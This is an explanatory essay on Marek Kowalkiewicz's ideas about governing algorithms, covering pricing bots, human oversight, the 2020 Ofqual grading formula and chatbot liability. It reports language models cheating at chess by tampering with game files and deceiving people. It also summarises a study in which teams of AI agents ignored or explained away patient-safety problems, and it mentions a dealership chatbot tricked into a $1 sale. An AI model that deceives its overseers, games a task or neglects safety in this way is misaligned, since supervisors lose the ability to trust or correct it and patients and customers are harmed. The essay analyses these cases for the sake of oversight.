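# Marek Kowalkiewicz on how organizations and governments should govern algorithms

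## Who Kowalkiewicz is and why he thinks algorithms need governing

Marek Kowalkiewicz is a Polish-born professor of digital economy at Queensland University of Technology (QUT) in Brisbane, Australia. He writes and lectures for general audiences about algorithms, the step-by-step instructions that computers follow, and what happens when people let software buy, sell and decide without approving each action. He published his first book, *The Economy of Algorithms: AI and the Rise of the Digital Minions*, in 2024. He argues that such software now takes part in the economy alongside people and companies, and that it tends to go wrong when nobody is watching. His advice on governing algorithms (who sets them to work, who checks them, and who answers for the results) starts from these claims.

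### From SAP to the Brisbane chair

Kowalkiewicz came to the subject as a software researcher. His staff profile, QUT's *Professor Marek Kowalkiewicz*, lists a master's degree in business information systems (2002) and a doctorate (2006), both from Poznan University of Economics. His early papers are technical, including one on reliably extracting content from web pages. He then held a fellowship at Microsoft Research Asia and several posts at SAP, the German maker of business software. In Singapore, according to Saxton's *Marek Kowalkiewicz*, a speakers' agency biography, he managed research at SAP's largest Asian lab and co-founded the company's first machine learning lab. He later moved to Silicon Valley as a senior director. He told QUT that he looked after SAP's developer culture there, which meant helping tens of thousands of engineers feel that their work was "cool".

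He took up the QUT chair in 2015. The chair's *Our Team* page describes it as a joint venture between the university, the consulting firm PwC, the city's promotion agency Brisbane Marketing and the Queensland government, so he has worked closely with the kinds of organization he writes about. Saxton also credits him with contributing to Queensland's digital economy strategy. Two academic papers he co-wrote in this period, before ChatGPT's release, already contain both parts of his later advice. In 2019 he, Scholta, Mertens and Becker published a model of how online government might develop from a "one-stop shop" into a "no-stop shop", and in 2020 he and four other researchers analyzed business models for software that shops on a consumer's behalf.

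He finished the English text of the book in early 2023, as people were first seeing GPT-4, the OpenAI model then behind ChatGPT. Bristol University Press and the Australian publisher Black Inc published it a year later, and it won the technology prize at the 2024 Australian Business Book Awards.

*Sterowani algorytmami* (roughly "Steered by Algorithms"; Kowalkiewicz, 2025), the updated Polish edition, has a sharper introduction aimed at managers. He asks them whether they can explain to their board why a system made a particular decision, whether they know when it might be wrong, and whether they have a plan B. He thinks most people would have to answer no. He mentions that he, the translator and Anthropic's chatbot Claude polished every chapter together. He also writes that he has advised hundreds of organizations, from family firms to state and national governments, and has seen companies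 go bankrupt after handing too much control to machines. He doesn't name any of the bankrupt companies in the introduction, though they would be the best evidence he could offer.

### Three economies

Kowalkiewicz divides recent economic history into three stages, with dates given by his publisher, Bristol University Press (2024). The twentieth century was the economy of corporations, when business people focused on building and expanding large companies. The first two decades of the twenty-first brought the economy of people, as the internet let individuals reach a mass market on their own. *Adapting to the economy of algorithms*, Yanir Seroussi's (2024) reading notes on Kowalkiewicz's book, gives the example of YouTube personalities who became more popular than some television channels. The present stage is the economy of algorithms, in which software has begun to compete with both corporations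 and individuals.

In Kowalkiewicz's scheme, each new economy joins the older ones rather than replacing them. His book makes this clearer than the What's the BUZZ? podcast episode *How AI Agents Will Change The Way We Work*, in which he says that the economy of corporations "shifted into" the economy of people. In a passage from the book that Seroussi quotes, corporations use algorithms to run their operations and make decisions, individuals use them to enter markets that were once closed to them, and algorithms also buy, sell and invest "without active human or corporate control". This coexistence is the important part of the scheme for anyone trying to govern algorithms, because it means that a company or a person is usually still behind the software.

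The scheme is rough as history. Its dates are round, and in his talks Kowalkiewicz supports it with stories and does not estimate how much trade algorithms conduct. It is more useful for noticing algorithms as a new kind of participant in trade than for measuring their share of it.

Why should this be happening now, when algorithms are thousands of years old? The AI researcher Toby Walsh put that question to him at the book's Sydney launch, and the recording, UNSW Centre for Ideas' *Economy of Algorithms*, has the fullest version of his answer. He names three causes:

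- Networks now connect algorithms to other algorithms, and to people and organizations all over the world.
- Algorithms have become more sophisticated, and therefore more autonomous.
- Businesses have recently worked out how to make money from software that is both connected and autonomous. One website he showed the audience rents out shopping bots for as little as half an hour.

AI belongs mainly under the second cause. When Walsh wondered whether the book should have been called *The Economy of AI*, Kowalkiewicz replied that very crude algorithms had already had large effects. His favorite example is a pair of bots that two Amazon booksellers used in 2011 to price the same book about the genetics of flies. One set its price at 99 percent of its rival's, the other at 127 percent, so each full round multiplied the price by about 1.26. At that rate, a book that starts at $100 passes $20 million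 in under 60 rounds. The real one reached almost $24 million before a person stepped in. Neither bot was intelligent, but the price kept rising because each reacted to the other and nobody was checking.

He also distrusts "AI" as a label. He told Walsh that much of what he taught as AI 20 years earlier now counts as ordinary algorithms and data structures. The drawback of his broader term, "algorithm", is that it groups a two-line pricing rule with a large language model, though the two fail in very different ways.

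### From instructions to economic actors

Kowalkiewicz told Walsh that when British school leavers protested in August 2020 against the algorithm that had set their exam grades, he was at first baffled that anyone would pick a fight with a piece of code. Watching the protests changed his mind, and he came to see algorithms as actors of some kind. In *The Economy of Algorithms Is Here*, the introduction to the English edition, he grants that algorithms are still technically sets of instructions, but says that their impact has gone far beyond what that description suggests.

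Kowalkiewicz's argument rests on a distinction between tools and agents. Tax software is a tool because it helps a person fill in a return, but nobody expects it to file the return by itself, as a human tax agent would. He considers NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars an agent because it makes many of its own decisions, even though it receives regular directions from Earth. His definition does not require consciousness or human-like thought. On the podcast, he adds that algorithms deserve the name "economic agents" because they now create and consume value.

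Kowalkiewicz thinks people are badly prepared for this because humans did not evolve alongside tools that act by themselves. Most of us would see a pickaxe that chopped on its own as divine or devilish. Agents are also hard to understand. Kowalkiewicz spent years researching and building recommender systems, the software that picks the next song or video, yet he admits he could not explain why a smart speaker plays each song during dinner. In the Polish introduction, he compares this to a refused loan, which a bank manager may be just as unable to explain.

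People often compare algorithms with humans, but Kowalkiewicz told the Sydney audience that he prefers to give them a category of their own rather than treat software as a sort of person. His technical background made the separate category hard for him to accept, but he favors it because it brings up questions that people would otherwise not ask. He showed a video of a police officer trying to stop a driverless car, which then moved off. The operator, Cruise, said that the car was only heading for a safer place to stop, and the police issued no citation. Kowalkiewicz was not sure whom they could have cited. When he told his mother about refrigerators that restock themselves, she asked how you would advertise to one. Another question is whether we should try to stop people from sending bots to buy concert tickets, or whether everybody should get a bot.

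If an algorithm is its own kind of economic actor, a company may try to avoid responsibility by blaming it. Air Canada tried this when it argued that the chatbot that had misinformed one of its customers was a separate entity. Kowalkiewicz rejects that argument. He told Walsh that the chatbot was obviously a piece of software that the business had released to its customers. So he seems to use the category to think about what algorithms do, without suggesting that they should take the blame in place of their owners. It would help if he said this more often, because a company's lawyers might use the phrase "algorithms as economic actors" to support the kind of argument Air Canada made.

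### Minions and overlords

Kowalkiewicz bases his advice on a metaphor from the *Despicable Me* films, in which a crowd of small yellow creatures called minions serve a master named Gru. The minions are eager and energetic, and they cause havoc. In the metaphor, people are Gru and algorithms are "digital minions". Kowalkiewicz chose the term because, he told Walsh, algorithms tend to be reliable while someone is watching and to produce disasters once that person looks away. If you tell them to build a house and then leave to get a coffee, you come back to a fire.

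Kowalkiewicz contrasts digital minions with the "computer overlords" of popular imagination. People can only obey or resist an overlord, whereas a minion is useful but limited and needs a supervisor. Thinking of algorithms as minions shifts the sensible worry from being conquered to being careless. In *Digital Minions in Action*, an interview with the conference organizers Masters and Robots, he estimates that driverless cars, robot vacuum cleaners and similar machines work very well about 80 percent of the time, and that disaster can strike in the other 20. He gives no source for the figures, and they are surely too neat to cover such different machines. He uses them to illustrate his claim that somebody has to be ready to step in, a need he expects to last beyond the next five years.

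Kowalkiewicz warns against taking the minion metaphor literally, and it has two weaknesses. It brings back some of the human comparison he wanted to avoid, since minions have moods and intentions. It also fits mistakes better than deceit. A minion misunderstands its orders, but in a later talk, which ADAPT's *How autonomous AI and algorithmic power are changing business* summarizes, Kowalkiewicz warned that AI agents may deceive people to achieve their aims, and he pointed to language models that had tampered with game files to cheat at chess. By then he was also describing AI as "alien intelligence". Looking over a minion's shoulder is a reasonable safeguard against clumsiness but a weaker one against software that can mislead whoever is looking, which may be why he called in the same talk for new governance frameworks centered on transparency and continuous human oversight.

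### The nine rules

The last third of the book turns all this into nine rules. Seroussi's notes list the rules under their three headings. They also include Kowalkiewicz's label for corporations that follow the rules well, RACERS, which stands for Revenue Automation, Continuous Evolution and Relationship Saturation.

| Heading | Part of RACERS | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Be the minion master | Revenue Automation | 1. Automate relentlessly but mindfully<br>2. Build an army of digital minions<br>3. Empower your people |
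| Be relentlessly curious | Continuous Evolution | 4. Launch new value propositions<br>5. Start a digital evolution<br>6. Stay curious |
| Be boldly optimistic | Relationship Saturation | 7. Maximize customer value<br>8. Build digital ecosystems<br>9. Create a bold future |

Most of these are rules for business success. "Build digital ecosystems", for example, doesn't cover how a benefits agency should handle appeals or which decisions a bank should never automate. Seroussi, who liked the book, describes it as mostly aimed at business leaders, and Kowalkiewicz told Walsh that the section with the rules was for people interested in business or in being conscious consumers.

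His advice on governance therefore has to be pieced together. Some of it is in his rules, especially the word "mindfully" in the first and the concern for employees in the third. Some is in the closing chapter, "Human Agency", whose theme he states in the introduction: "As algorithms gain agency, we need to ensure we do not lose ours." The rest comes from talks and interviews. ADAPT's *How AI is transforming the role of the public servant*, for example, reports a talk he gave to public-sector leaders on accountability and guardrails. These sources are uneven. When Walsh asked him how universities should apply the first rule, Kowalkiewicz said he had never thought about it, then gave a decent but improvised answer that shouldn't be treated as a fully developed policy.

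### An optimist who wants the off switch

Kowalkiewicz told QUT that he is "an optimist by nature" and also a "possibilist", meaning someone who believes that technology can change the world for the better. The second term is more exact, because believing that technology can improve the world doesn't mean expecting that it will. In the book's introduction he rejects the labels of tech evangelist and tech alarmist, and he advised QUT's readers to amplify what is good, limit what is bad, and leave the big decisions to people. He told Walsh that he would be the last person to let any AI algorithm be autonomous, and that people will always be needed, if only to operate the off switch.

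Kowalkiewicz doubts that AI will take over the world. In the Masters and Robots interview, he said that AI is a technology and not an all-powerful entity. His reason, given on the podcast, was that AI systems are "almost hilarious" outside their narrow specialties. That claim has aged badly, because the leading models of late 2026 are far broader than the ones he was describing. It is also hard to reconcile with his own later talk of alien intelligence that exceeds human benchmarks. But the case for supervision doesn't depend on that claim, and if anything, people have more reason to supervise software as it becomes more capable.

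The danger he takes most seriously comes from people. Some of it comes from inattention, when organizations buy systems they do not understand, let them make important decisions and fail to monitor them. Corporate choices are another source. He told Masters and Robots that Amazon Go shops did not accept cash because of company policy, not a technical limit, and that a maker of smart fridges could similarly decide that its fridges will order food only from certain suppliers. He thought European rules might restrain such choices, while American or Australian ones might not.

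He is less settled on who should restrain algorithms. In the same interview he said that regulation always arrives late and that "AI literacy", a working understanding of what these systems do and where they fail, matters much more. At the Sydney launch, when Walsh pressed him on how people could keep their agency against very large technology companies, he put his hope in public institutions and in rules that governments would agree on together. Literacy may well help a customer to distrust a chatbot, but it is harder to see how it would help someone whose only fridge will order from just one shop.

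## Supervising algorithms that do the work

Organizations can decide how to run their own algorithms without waiting for governments. Kowalkiewicz's advice to them comes mainly from the first three of his nine rules: automate relentlessly but mindfully, build an army of digital minions, and empower your people. He also insists on keeping a human in the loop, meaning a person who can check, change or stop what an algorithm does. The rules and this requirement together describe how to delegate work to software without losing control of it.

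### Deciding what to hand over

In the UNSW Centre for Ideas recording, Kowalkiewicz says that managers practicing mindful automation should first decide what value they want to preserve, then automate everything else. For a university, he says, that means protecting the conversations and personal connections that help students develop, while automating enrollment and the search for suitable courses. A university that skips the first step will go "straight into online delivery".

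This order is sensible because a manager who starts with what the software can do will probably automate whatever is easiest. But the line is harder to draw than his example suggests. He would automate course choice, yet a student torn between two courses may need the kind of conversation he wants to protect.

In a LinkedIn post about the first rule, Kowalkiewicz warns that when AI removes the biggest bottleneck in a project, another one "almost just as narrow" will appear. Nobody noticed it because the first bottleneck was holding everything up. Suppose a lender can check 10 loan applications, value 12 homes and draw up 14 contracts a day, so it completes 10 loans. If software makes the checks instant, the lender completes only 12, because it has to wait for the valuations. Kowalkiewicz recommends redesigning the whole process to remove several bottlenecks at a time.

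He is less prescriptive about private life. He told Masters and Robots that there is no definitive answer to how much a person should delegate, since some people will gladly let software do their shopping and others will want to choose for themselves. It also depends on the decision, from subscribing to everyday products to choosing a child's school. Preference is a better guide for groceries than for schools, because the household that delegates the shopping also eats the food, while a parent who delegates the choice of school is deciding for the child who has to attend. People might also consider how easily they could reverse the decision, since the wrong milk costs only a few dollars to replace but a poor choice of school could take a year to undo.

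### Armies and welders

Kowalkiewicz said little in Sydney about the second rule, the army of digital minions. He came closest when he described "shadow automators", such as someone who wrote on an internet forum that they had automated their job and done nothing for six years. He calls such people digital minion masters, and said that employers occasionally fire them. Employers have reason to worry, because if only one person knows the software exists, nobody else can check it, and in this case that person had stopped working.

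Kowalkiewicz illustrated the third rule with the story of a family-owned steel fabricator north of Brisbane. Its managing director bought laser scanners, augmented reality headsets and plasma-cutting robots. Instead of firing anyone, the director encouraged the welders to learn digital design and software development. Kowalkiewicz said they turned out to be great designers because they understood the material and its constraints.

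He did not name the firm, but it is almost certainly Watkins Steel, the subject of Brisbane Business Hub's *Steeling yourself for the future* (2022). The company had invested more than $6 million in robotics and extended reality since 2015. Its employees, who used to measure building sites with a tape measure and notepad, now scan each site with a laser and walk through a virtual model. The director, Des Watkins, says the company offers its staff whatever training they want.

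Kowalkiewicz is the only source for the claim that nobody lost a job, but it is plausible, partly because the company was growing. Its scanning work led to a second business, Holovision, which by 2022 was growing faster than the steel business. A firm with new work to offer can retrain its welders, but one that automates to shrink its payroll would find the example much harder to follow.

Retraining also helps with supervision. Someone who has spent years welding joints is more likely to notice when a computer's design for one won't work. Kowalkiewicz suggests that people use ChatGPT as a tutor when they learn new skills, as long as they remember that it might be 10 or 20 percent wrong every now and then. This advice is risky because beginners are the least able to spot the errors, since they have nothing like the welders' knowledge of steel to test the answers against.

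### How a book came to cost $24 million

Kowalkiewicz's standard example of missing supervision is a pair of Amazon pricing bots from 2011. The biologist Michael Eisen, whose lab wanted to buy a book about flies, watched its price rise for more than a week and worked out both bots' pricing rules. Eisen reported in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011) that a seller called profnath set its price once a day at 0.9983 times the price of its rival, bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook raised its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's.

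Each full round therefore multiplied the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.2684. If bordeebook's copy had started at $100, its price after *n* rounds would have been 100 × 1.2684ⁿ, and it would have reached the peak of $23,698,655.93 after about 52 rounds, or less than two months at one round a day. With the rounded multipliers that Kowalkiewicz quotes, it would have taken about 54 rounds. The more expensive copy already cost about $2.2 million when Eisen's lab noticed it, and it reached the peak only ten rounds later.

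Each rule made some sense by itself. Profnath presumably wanted to be the cheapest seller by a tiny margin. Eisen's best guess is that bordeebook didn't own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if an order came in, so it needed to charge more than profnath. The price kept rising because the product of the two sellers' multipliers was above 1. If it had been below 1, the price would have drifted down. Neither seller could have discovered this by studying its own process, so the redesign that Kowalkiewicz recommends would not have been enough unless somebody also looked at how the bots interacted.

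Simple safeguards would have caught the problem early. The table assumes that bordeebook's copy starts at $100.

| Safeguard | Round in which it takes effect | Bordeebook's price |
|---|---|---|
| Alert when the price has doubled | 3 | $204 |
| Cap of $500 | 7 | $500 |
| Alert at ten times the starting price | 10 | $1,078 |
| None | 52 | over $23 million |

Either seller could have stopped the spiral alone. If bordeebook had capped its price at $500, profnath's price would have settled at $499.15. If profnath had set the same cap, bordeebook's price would have stopped at about $635. A cap works even when no one is watching, but it can leave an inflated price in place for months (used copies of this book started at $35.54). An alert gives anyone who reads it the chance to find out what went wrong.

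It isn't clear who corrected the prices. The Scholarly Kitchen (2011) credits profnath, while UPI (2011) reports Eisen's view that it was probably an Amazon worker. The correction did not fix the whole problem. Profnath's price fell to $106.23 and bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97, again 1.27059 times as much, so bordeebook's rule was still running. If profnath's was too, the two sellers were about 51 rounds of repricing from another $24 million book.

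### Checks and off switches

AI can now produce a great many contracts and marketing plans, and these take much longer to check than a price, which is a single number. According to *When AI algorithms become economic agents*, Schneider Electric's summary of a podcast with him, Kowalkiewicz argued that quality, trust and validation had become the most expensive parts of using AI, even as its output got cheaper. The summary includes no figures, but the claim follows from his point about bottlenecks. Once software writes the drafts, checking them is often the slowest step, so a company that buys the software also needs to budget for the checking.

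Supervisors also need a way to act on what they find. Reletter's directory entry for Kowalkiewicz's newsletter, *The Economy of Algorithms*, includes the opening of a late-2025 issue, "Does It Work in a Cave?" It describes how thousands of Eight Sleep customers woke at 3 a.m. on October 20 in $2,000 beds that had "turned into saunas". They could not cool the beds, recline them or override the controls.

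Two days later the company announced a remedy. Eight Sleep's *Latest posts from Engineering* describes a Backup Mode, in which the phone app connects directly to the bed over Bluetooth when the cloud or Wi-Fi is down. Customers can then change the temperature, flatten the base or turn the bed off. The earlier controls depended on the infrastructure that had failed. An off switch has to keep working when the rest of the system doesn't, and a buyer can test this in advance by disconnecting the network and trying the switch.

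### When the person in the loop doesn't help

The people in those beds knew what was wrong and badly wanted to fix it. In offices, the controls often work, but the person in charge of them doesn't use them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, examines why in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It warns organizations against assuming that their human supervisors have the authority to overrule a system, the means to do it, and a clear idea of when they should.

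Polish job centers had all three problems. Between 2014 and 2019 they used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help each person got. Advisers could officially change the category, but they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to disagree, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes.

People also trust machines too readily, a tendency researchers call automation bias. Kowalkiewicz began another late-2025 newsletter issue, "Force the Critic", with the cats that British settlers brought to Australia in 1788. The cats looked playful but were lethal to small marsupials that had never seen such hunters. A confident wrong answer from a computer can catch people off guard in a similar way. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system.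 When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their experience.

Kowalkiewicz expects people to stand ready to help when a driverless car gets into difficulty, but according to the research that EDPS reviews, people are bad at this kind of sudden handover. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described the underlying difficulty in 1983: companies automate a job because the machine does it better, then ask a person to make sure the machine is doing it properly.

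EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues. Supervisors need a way to intervene, enough information to judge the system's decisions, the freedom to overrule them, and intentions that fit the role. Kowalkiewicz's off switch meets only the first. The Amazon sellers could have changed their prices at any time, but they weren't looking at them. Some of the Polish advisers could see a mistake but lacked permission to correct it.

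Intentions are probably the hardest to arrange. EDPS describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, some of whom received recommendations from an AI system. Participants were no more inclined to follow a system designed to reduce bias than one that wasn't, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. If a bank rewards its staff for approving loans quickly, giving them an override button won't make them use it.

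EDPS also warns against using human supervisors as an excuse to deploy a poor system. This warning usefully corrects Kowalkiewicz's estimate that many autonomous machines work very well about 80 percent of the time. A robot vacuum cleaner that needs rescuing one day in five is a nuisance, but if a system that grants benefits failed as often, the agency should fix or withdraw it before deciding who should supervise it.

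### How often to look

Even a well-placed supervisor cannot watch everything. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, that public models can now complete tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. This figure is a "time horizon", the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, researchers estimate how long a human expert needs for each task, then fit a curve to the system's results.

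A 27-hour task takes more than three working days, so an employer who pays somebody to follow every step loses much of the benefit of delegating it. But if the system fails half the time, the employer can't simply accept the result either. Constant watching makes sense when someone is trying out a simple bot for an afternoon. For long tasks, it is usually better to check the finished work and a few important points along the way.

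How well that works depends on the task. The 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers, such as a program that either passes its tests or doesn't. AI systems do less well where success is a matter of judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). An organization could therefore rely on automatic tests for most of the checkable work and have its people concentrate on the rest. This would also make Kowalkiewicz's first rule more precise, since "automate everything else" doesn't address whether anyone can tell if the automated work was done well.

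When there are too many decisions to review each one, EDPS suggests checking a sample and checking risky or uncertain cases more often. But reviewers usually find a mistake after it has done harm, and a person whose case falls outside the sample gets no review. Sampling therefore suits product descriptions better than refusals of disability benefits.

Organizations can test the reviewers too. Airport security systems insert fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments, then tell the screeners whether they caught them. A company could similarly add known errors to a batch of AI-written reports. If its reviewers miss most of them, they are probably missing many real errors too.

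### Putting someone in charge

Building an army of digital minions raises a further difficulty, because agents that behave well alone may behave worse in a group. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of one project manager and eight programmers, using five Anthropic models. In one task, the agents had to build software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, which in this scenario was fatal if missed. They were told to catch at least 95 percent of cases and to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

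No agent or team could meet both goals. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 27 of them would cost an average of at least $1,445 per patient, even with no false alarms. The agents had to decide how much safety to trade for savings, and teams gave up far more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. The gap was about one to five points for the two least capable models, but the researchers found no clear link between capability and the size of the gap across all their tasks.

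The researchers attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in a team were less likely to test the whole system for harm, and more likely to ignore any problem they found, explain it away or leave it to others. On the sepsis task, having agents review one another's work did not close the gap, even when the researchers told the reviewers to look for safety problems across the whole system. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety did not close it either.

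The most reliable approach was for the project manager to write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work and to name one agent as safety lead, with the power to change any file in the project. Appointing a safety lead alone was effective with three of the five models and gave uneven results with the other two.

In the study by Srinivasan and colleagues, even the safety lead was an AI agent, so the result may not apply to human supervisors. The EDPS recommends that a second person review critical decisions, and people may be better at this than the agents were. Still, the study gives companies a reason to distrust any arrangement in which everyone is supposed to monitor the algorithms. Kowalkiewicz is right that somebody has to be able to step in, and his advice to keep and retrain experienced staff gives a company good candidates for the job. In his talks and interviews, though,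 he does not say who this should be, how often they should check the algorithms, or what they may stop.

This supervision can be simple. It would have been enough for bordeebook to assign one employee to get an alert whenever a price doubled, with authority to correct the price and switch off the pricing rule.

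## Who answers for an automated decision

A bookseller that leaves a pricing bot unwatched mostly harms itself. But when an algorithm makes a decision about someone else, that person needs to know who will explain it, who can correct it and who will pay for any damage.

### The 2020 exam grades

Kowalkiewicz's main public-sector example is the algorithm that graded England's school leavers in August 2020. The government had canceled that year's exams because of Covid-19, so the exam regulator, Ofqual, had to produce A-level grades, which decide most university places, without exams. In the Polish edition of his book, Kowalkiewicz lists three inputs: the grade teachers predicted for each student, the student's rank in the class, and the school's results over the previous three years.

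The list is right, but the inputs did not count equally. According to Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), the predicted grades played no part in large classes. A formula set how many students at each school could get each grade, and the teachers' ranking settled which students got them. For each grade, the formula was:

P = c + r(q − p)

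Here *c* is the share of the school's recent students who earned that grade or better. The term *p* is the share predicted for those students from national data and the exams they took at 16, and *q* is the same prediction for this year's class. The term *r* is the proportion of students whose earlier results were on record, and *P* is the share of this year's class that could get the grade.

At a hypothetical school, nobody has earned an A*, the top grade, in a subject for three years. This year's class of 30 resembles the earlier ones, except that a student who was in the top tenth nationally at 16 has replaced someone near the middle. In an illustrative Ofqual table, 36.1 percent of students in the top tenth went on to get an A*, against 0.5 percent of those in the fifth tenth. If everyone's earlier results are on record, the new student raises the school's quota from zero to about 0.36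 of an A*, which rounds down to zero. The student could get at best an A, even if every teacher predicted an A*. Two such students would raise the quota to 0.71, enough for one A*, which would go to whichever of them the teachers had ranked higher.

Kowalkiewicz writes that a student could not get the top grade in math if nobody at their school had earned it for three years. This is slightly too strong, because a much better class could raise the quota, and Ofqual's final adjustment of the national grade boundaries could still give the grade to a student who had narrowly missed it. But neither depended on what the student had done since the age of 16, except through their teachers' ranking.

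Kowalkiewicz says that classes with fewer than 15 students relied on teachers' predictions alone, but that was true only below five. Between five and 15, Ofqual blended the predictions with the formula, using a measure of class size that included earlier years. A class of eight at a school with 24 entries over the previous three years counted as 12, so the teachers' predictions got a weight of 30 percent.

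Small classes gained because their grades could come from teachers alone, and teachers tended to be generous. In Latin, where 72 percent of schools and colleges had few enough students for this, the share of A*s was 19.2 percentage points above the statistical prediction. In math it was only 0.2 points above. Kowalkiewicz adds that the smaller schools that benefited were usually private.

Kowalkiewicz writes that almost 36 percent of students got one grade less than their teachers had predicted, and 3 percent got two grades less. These percentages are close to Ofqual's, which are 35.6 and 3.3 percent, plus 0.2 percent lowered by three grades or more, but Ofqual's are shares of 718,276 grades rather than of students. Most students take several A levels, so the share of students who had at least one grade lowered was probably well above 39 percent. Kowalkiewicz also says that about 15,000 students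 missed out on their chosen course, but gives no source.

Ofqual dropped the algorithm the day after students protested outside the education ministry. Students then received the teachers' grade or the algorithm's, whichever was higher, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020). The 2.2 percent of A-level grades that the algorithm had raised were therefore not lowered again. Kowalkiewicz wrongly says that grades then depended only on teachers' predictions.

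Ofqual distrusted the teachers' grades because they would have increased the share of A*s from 7.7 percent in 2019 to 13.9 percent, and students with cautious teachers would have lost out to those with generous ones. The government had also directed Ofqual to keep overall results similar to those of previous years as far as possible. When Boris Johnson, then prime minister, blamed a "mutant" algorithm, he was blaming software that had done what his own government wanted. Toby Walsh makes much the same point in the UNSW Centre for Ideas recording, where he says the algorithm did precisely what its designers had specified.

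Walsh thought even a perfect algorithm would have caused trouble, because the wider system was broken. A single set of grades decided too much of a young person's future. In a normal year, students could at least ask another human examiner to re-mark their papers, but in 2020 they couldn't. Kowalkiewicz thought people end up protesting because they, and often the designers, don't understand how limited algorithms are.

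Walsh's explanation fits the case better, since Ofqual knew a good deal about its algorithm's limits. When it tested the method on 2019 results, leaving out the smallest groups, the predictions came within one grade of the real result for more than 90 percent of students in 51 of 55 subjects. But a student can lose a university place over a single grade. Ofqual also assumed in these tests that teachers had ranked their students correctly.

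### Three questions for managers

Kowalkiewicz treats the exam grades as a warning to anyone who runs an organization. He offers managers three good questions, about explaining a decision, knowing when the system may err and having a plan B.

Ofqual, however, could have given a respectable answer to all three. It could explain its grades with a formula, and it knew that no statistical model could reliably predict results for very small groups. It also had a fallback of sorts, because it had already collected the teachers' grades and could switch to them almost overnight.

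Ofqual had no good answer for the top student in the class. "Nobody at your school has done this well lately" is a clear explanation but a poor justification. Kowalkiewicz compares it to a bank refusing a company a loan because other companies on the same street hadn't repaid theirs. The bank's board might well accept that reason because its members aren't the ones being refused.

Managers should therefore ask a fourth question: what can the person affected do about a wrong decision, and how quickly? Ofqual offered unhappy students exams in the autumn, too late for university courses that started that same autumn.

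### The airline and its chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, shows what can happen when someone does have a way to challenge a company's software. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already traveled, but it linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for $1,630.36, and the airline refused to refund the difference between that price and the bereavement fare.

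Air Canada's argument was broader than the "separate entity" claim Kowalkiewicz described. The airline said it couldn't be liable for information from any of its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, and didn't explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, concluded that this argument in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". He ruled that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. He ordered the airline to pay $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of $812.02.

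The ruling rested on negligent misrepresentation, a long-established ground for suing. Air Canada lost because it hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and because Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. The requirement of reasonable reliance also matters for another of Kowalkiewicz's stories. He copied a trick that somebody had played on a Ford dealership's chatbot, telling it to agree to everything and to add that its answers were legally binding. It agreed to sell him a car for $1. Anyone who tried to enforce that deal would struggle to show that they had reasonably relied on a promise they had told the chatbot to make.

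Kowalkiewicz's description of algorithms as economic actors does not support Air Canada's defense, because acting in a market is different from bearing legal responsibility. A chatbot can quote a fare or promise a refund, but it has no money, so Moffatt could not have collected $650.88 from it. Kowalkiewicz places algorithms alongside people and corporations, but algorithms, unlike the other two, cannot own property or be sued. His other term, "agent", is less misleading than it sounds, because a business is ordinarily responsible for what its agents tell customers on its behalf. Air Canada would have been just as responsible if an employee had given Moffatt the same advice over the phone.

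Responsibility is harder to assign when no ordinary company is behind the software. In Sydney, Kowalkiewicz described attempts to turn whole organizations into code, such as investment funds that follow programmed rules for collecting and investing money. An investor who wanted to sue over losses in such a fund would first have to identify who was responsible. He said that thieves had stolen $2 billion from one business of this kind, which he didn't name.

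### California's answers

California has since barred anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule is in the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which a bill known as AB 316 added, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Its supporters were concerned about harms more serious than the cost of an airfare. The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) mentions cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide.

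The law doesn't make companies automatically liable. They can still argue that something else caused the harm or that nobody could have foreseen it. The second argument may become more attractive as AI systems grow harder to predict, and it could bring back some of what the law was meant to exclude. The law defines AI as a system that infers from its input how to produce its output. A fixed pricing rule like bordeebook's probably falls outside that definition, although Kowalkiewicz would call both the rule and an AI system algorithms.

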